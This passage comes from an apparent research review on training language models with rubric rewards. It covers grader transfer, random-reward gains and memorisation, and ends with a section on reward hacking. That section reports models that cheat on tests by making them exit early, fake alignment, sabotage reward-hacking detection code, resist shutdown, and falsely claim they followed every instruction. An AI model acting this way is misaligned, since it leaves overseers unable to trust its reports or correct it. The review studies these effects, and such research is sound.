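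The most useful test with a different judge used human readers. In the blind comparison by Xie and colleagues, members of the research team preferred the trained policy on 72 of 100 questions, while GPT-4o, whose verdicts had trained the probe, preferred it on 80. Most of the improvement therefore carried over to human readers, although they were not independent experts.

### Reusing the grader

A grader that works across subjects would save developers from collecting new labels for each one. Xie and colleagues tested whether probes transfer this way by training them on GPT-4o's verdicts in one subject and comparing the probes' verdicts with GPT-4o's in another. Macro-F1 measures agreement on single criteria, and the last column shows how closely a probe's total scores for whole responses followed GPT-4o's.

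| Trained on | Tested on | Macro-F1 | Correlation of total scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Science | 0.754 | 0.720 |
| Science | Medicine | 0.718 | 0.789 |
| Medicine | Medicine | 0.782 | 0.620 |
| Medicine | Science | 0.702 | 0.580 |

The probe trained on science lost little performance when applied to medicine. It judged single criteria less accurately than the probe trained on medicine, but its total scores tracked GPT-4o's more closely. This is encouraging for developers who want to reuse a judge that takes little compute to run. However, neither measure directly tests how well a judge ranks several responses to the same prompt, which GRPO requires, and all the comparisons used fixed responses.

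Models trained to write rubrics have transferred less well. Ding and colleagues tested theirs on RubricBench, where the task is to write a rubric that gives the higher score to the response people prefer. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Training on medical conversations raised accuracy from 48.9% to 51.9% for the four-billion-parameter model and from 50.0% to 52.4% for the eight-billion-parameter one. Even DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model, reached only 53.0%. The four-billion-parameter model improved on instruction following and code, but fell from 54.0% to 49.2% on science and mathematics.

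Yang and colleagues compared three models that other teams had trained to write rubrics with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which they simply asked for a rubric. On average over nine sets of response pairs, the trained models' rubrics identified the better response 65.1% to 67.7% of the time, against 71.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The trained models did better on ordinary chat (65.4% to 66.8%, against 63.0%) and much worse on mathematics (64.0% to 67.3%, against 79.6%). Part of the gap may reflect how much the underlying models know, since a model that can't solve a maths problem will struggle to specify what a correct solution must contain.

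The evidence that results carry over is weaker for process reward models, which have mostly been trained on mathematics. The TIPS method improved a model's ability to find errors much more in mathematical solutions than in records of agents using tools. The coding critic that Wang and colleagues trained only on benchmark tasks did no better than chance on real projects. Developers should therefore check a learned scorer against outcomes in the new setting before they train on its scores.

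### Gains from random rewards

A policy may score higher on a new test because it can solve problems that it couldn't solve before, because it uses its existing knowledge more reliably, or because it writes in a style that graders like. Experiments with random rewards show how much scores can rise when a policy uses its existing knowledge more reliably.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes a procedure in which the training code flips a fair coin for every response and gives a reward of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. If four responses receive rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0, GRPO computes advantages of +1, −1, +1 and −1, regardless of what the responses say. Correct and incorrect responses have the same chance of reinforcement, so the policy should learn nothing about the task.

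Yet *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy rewards, reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards for correct answers. About three-quarters of the gain therefore required no information about correctness. Models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test.

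One explanation is that clipping, the limit GRPO places on each update, strengthens a model's existing habits. Suppose the limit is 20%. A token with a probability of 0.9 would have to reach 1.08 to hit the upper limit, which is impossible, but it can hit the lower limit of 0.72. Clipping therefore blocks some decreases in the probability of tokens the policy already favours, but no increases. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has a habit of reasoning in computer code, which helps it with mathematics. Other researchers calculated that the bias from clipping is too small to matter, and found gains in some models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that training with clipping and random rewards mainly changes how widely the policy spreads its choices. It compares this to methods that improve reasoning by making a model more confident, with no feedback on its answers.

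Another explanation is that the model had memorised the test questions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore generated new arithmetic problems that the model could not have seen. Training on them with correct rewards steadily improved performance, while random rewards produced small, unstable gains or none, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. *Exploration vs Exploitation* replies that its training problems are not among the sources Qwen lists for the model's training data. That addresses the concern about the training problems, but the model could still have memorised the test questions.

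The dispute matters for rubrics because most of the rubric experiments use Qwen models. In the agent experiments by Gandhi and colleagues, random rewards alone gave a Qwen model more than a quarter of the gain from the best rubric method. Gunjal and colleagues compared two trained policies on GPQA-Diamond, so any benefit shared by both kinds of training should largely cancel out. The other GPQA gains above are measured against the untrained model, so they include any gain that an uninformative reward would have produced. The Llama result from Bhattarai and colleagues is harder to dismiss on these grounds, since Llama models gained little from random rewards.

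### Ability, better use of it, or style

There is strong evidence that models learn a style of answering. In the seven-benchmark comparison, training on example answers produced the largest or joint-largest gains on the judged benchmarks and the largest losses on both exams. A model can evidently learn to write answers that judges prefer while getting worse at choosing correct ones. Rao and Callison-Burch found that scores improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, while some criteria about content and facts remained unmet. Adjusting for answer length removed about half of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's gain on AlpacaEval.

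Style less easily explains a higher score on a multiple-choice exam, unless the model was previously failing to state its choice clearly. These gains fit well with the model making better use of what it already knows. A rubric can reward checking units or considering each option, and both habits should help on other science questions. It can teach the policy a new fact only if some rollout happens to contain it, because the policy is shown neither the rubric nor the reference answer.

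New ability is the hardest to demonstrate. Researchers often test for it by comparing the trained model with the best of many attempts by the untrained one. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports that, on new arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with correct rewards did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. This suggests that reinforcement learning can do more than select answers the model would have found anyway, at least when the reward is exact. The exam results for rubric-trained models don't include this comparison, so they don't show whether training added new ability or made the models use existing ability more consistently.

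### When reward hacking spreads

Bad behavior can also carry over. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in synthetic documents or in the prompt. One trick makes a test program exit early so that it appears to have passed. They then trained the model on programming environments from Anthropic's own training that were vulnerable to such tricks.

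The model learned to cheat on tests, as the researchers expected, but it also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

When the training prompt described reward hacking as acceptable in that setting, the model still learned to cheat but mostly did not develop the wider misconduct. One interpretation is that a model learns to act as a rule-breaker when it cheats against instructions, but not when it has permission. Preventing the cheating also reduced the wider misconduct, as did safety training on a wide range of situations. Ordinary safety training on chat prompts was less effective, as the model then behaved well in chat tests but continued to misbehave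 in agentic tasks.

A few months earlier, Taylor, Chua and colleagues had found a related effect. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), they fine-tuned models on about a thousand examples of harmless cheating in short tasks such as writing poems and simple functions. GPT-4.1 then cheated in new settings, tried to avoid being shut down, and gave some users harmful advice. The training used supervised examples, so the model didn't have to discover the cheating through reinforcement learning.

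In both studies, researchers helped the model learn the exploits by describing them or showing it examples. Models also differ in how readily they learn an exploit, and a model that never learns one can't generalise from it to other tasks. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Llama-3.1-8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers had primed it to hack, unlike Qwen models of similar size.

Neither study trained a policy with rubric rewards. Many rubric exploits, such as padding an answer or adding a stock disclaimer, are also less clearly dishonest than faking a test result, and the policy may have no sign that they are unwanted. The policy trained by He and colleagues learned to claim that it had followed every instruction, which is closer to the cheating in Anthropic's experiment. It is not yet known whether that kind of exploit spreads in the same way.

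### What a convincing test would include

A convincing test would use a large set of questions written after the model's training data was collected. Suppose that on 30% of the questions, one policy is right and the other is wrong. With 198 questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 3.9 points, so a 5-point gain could easily be chance. With 1,500 questions, the standard error would be 1.4 points. Shuffling the answer options and repeating the exam doesn't make up for having too few questions, because the questions stay the same.

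The developer would train several policies with the rubric reward and as many with random rewards, using the same starting model, prompts and number of steps. They would also train a set on a judge's single score to measure what the criteria add. They should fix the rule for choosing a checkpoint before anyone sees the test results, as when Bhattarai and colleagues selected theirs by its score on held-out rubrics. They should also report the results of any supervised stage separately.

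It also helps to change the subject, the format and the grader separately before changing them together. If a medical policy improves on HealthBench but declines on MedQA, a change of subject was not the cause, because both test medicine. For open-ended answers, the graders should include a model from another family and human experts who don't know which policy wrote each answer, and the answers should be of similar length. Giving the untrained model many attempts at each problem would show whether the trained policy solves anything new.

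Finally, the developer would look for unwanted behavior changes on tasks very different from those the rubric covers, such as false claims about completed work or tampering with tests. These checks should include agentic tasks with real tools, since Anthropic's model passed the chat tests but misbehaved elsewhere.
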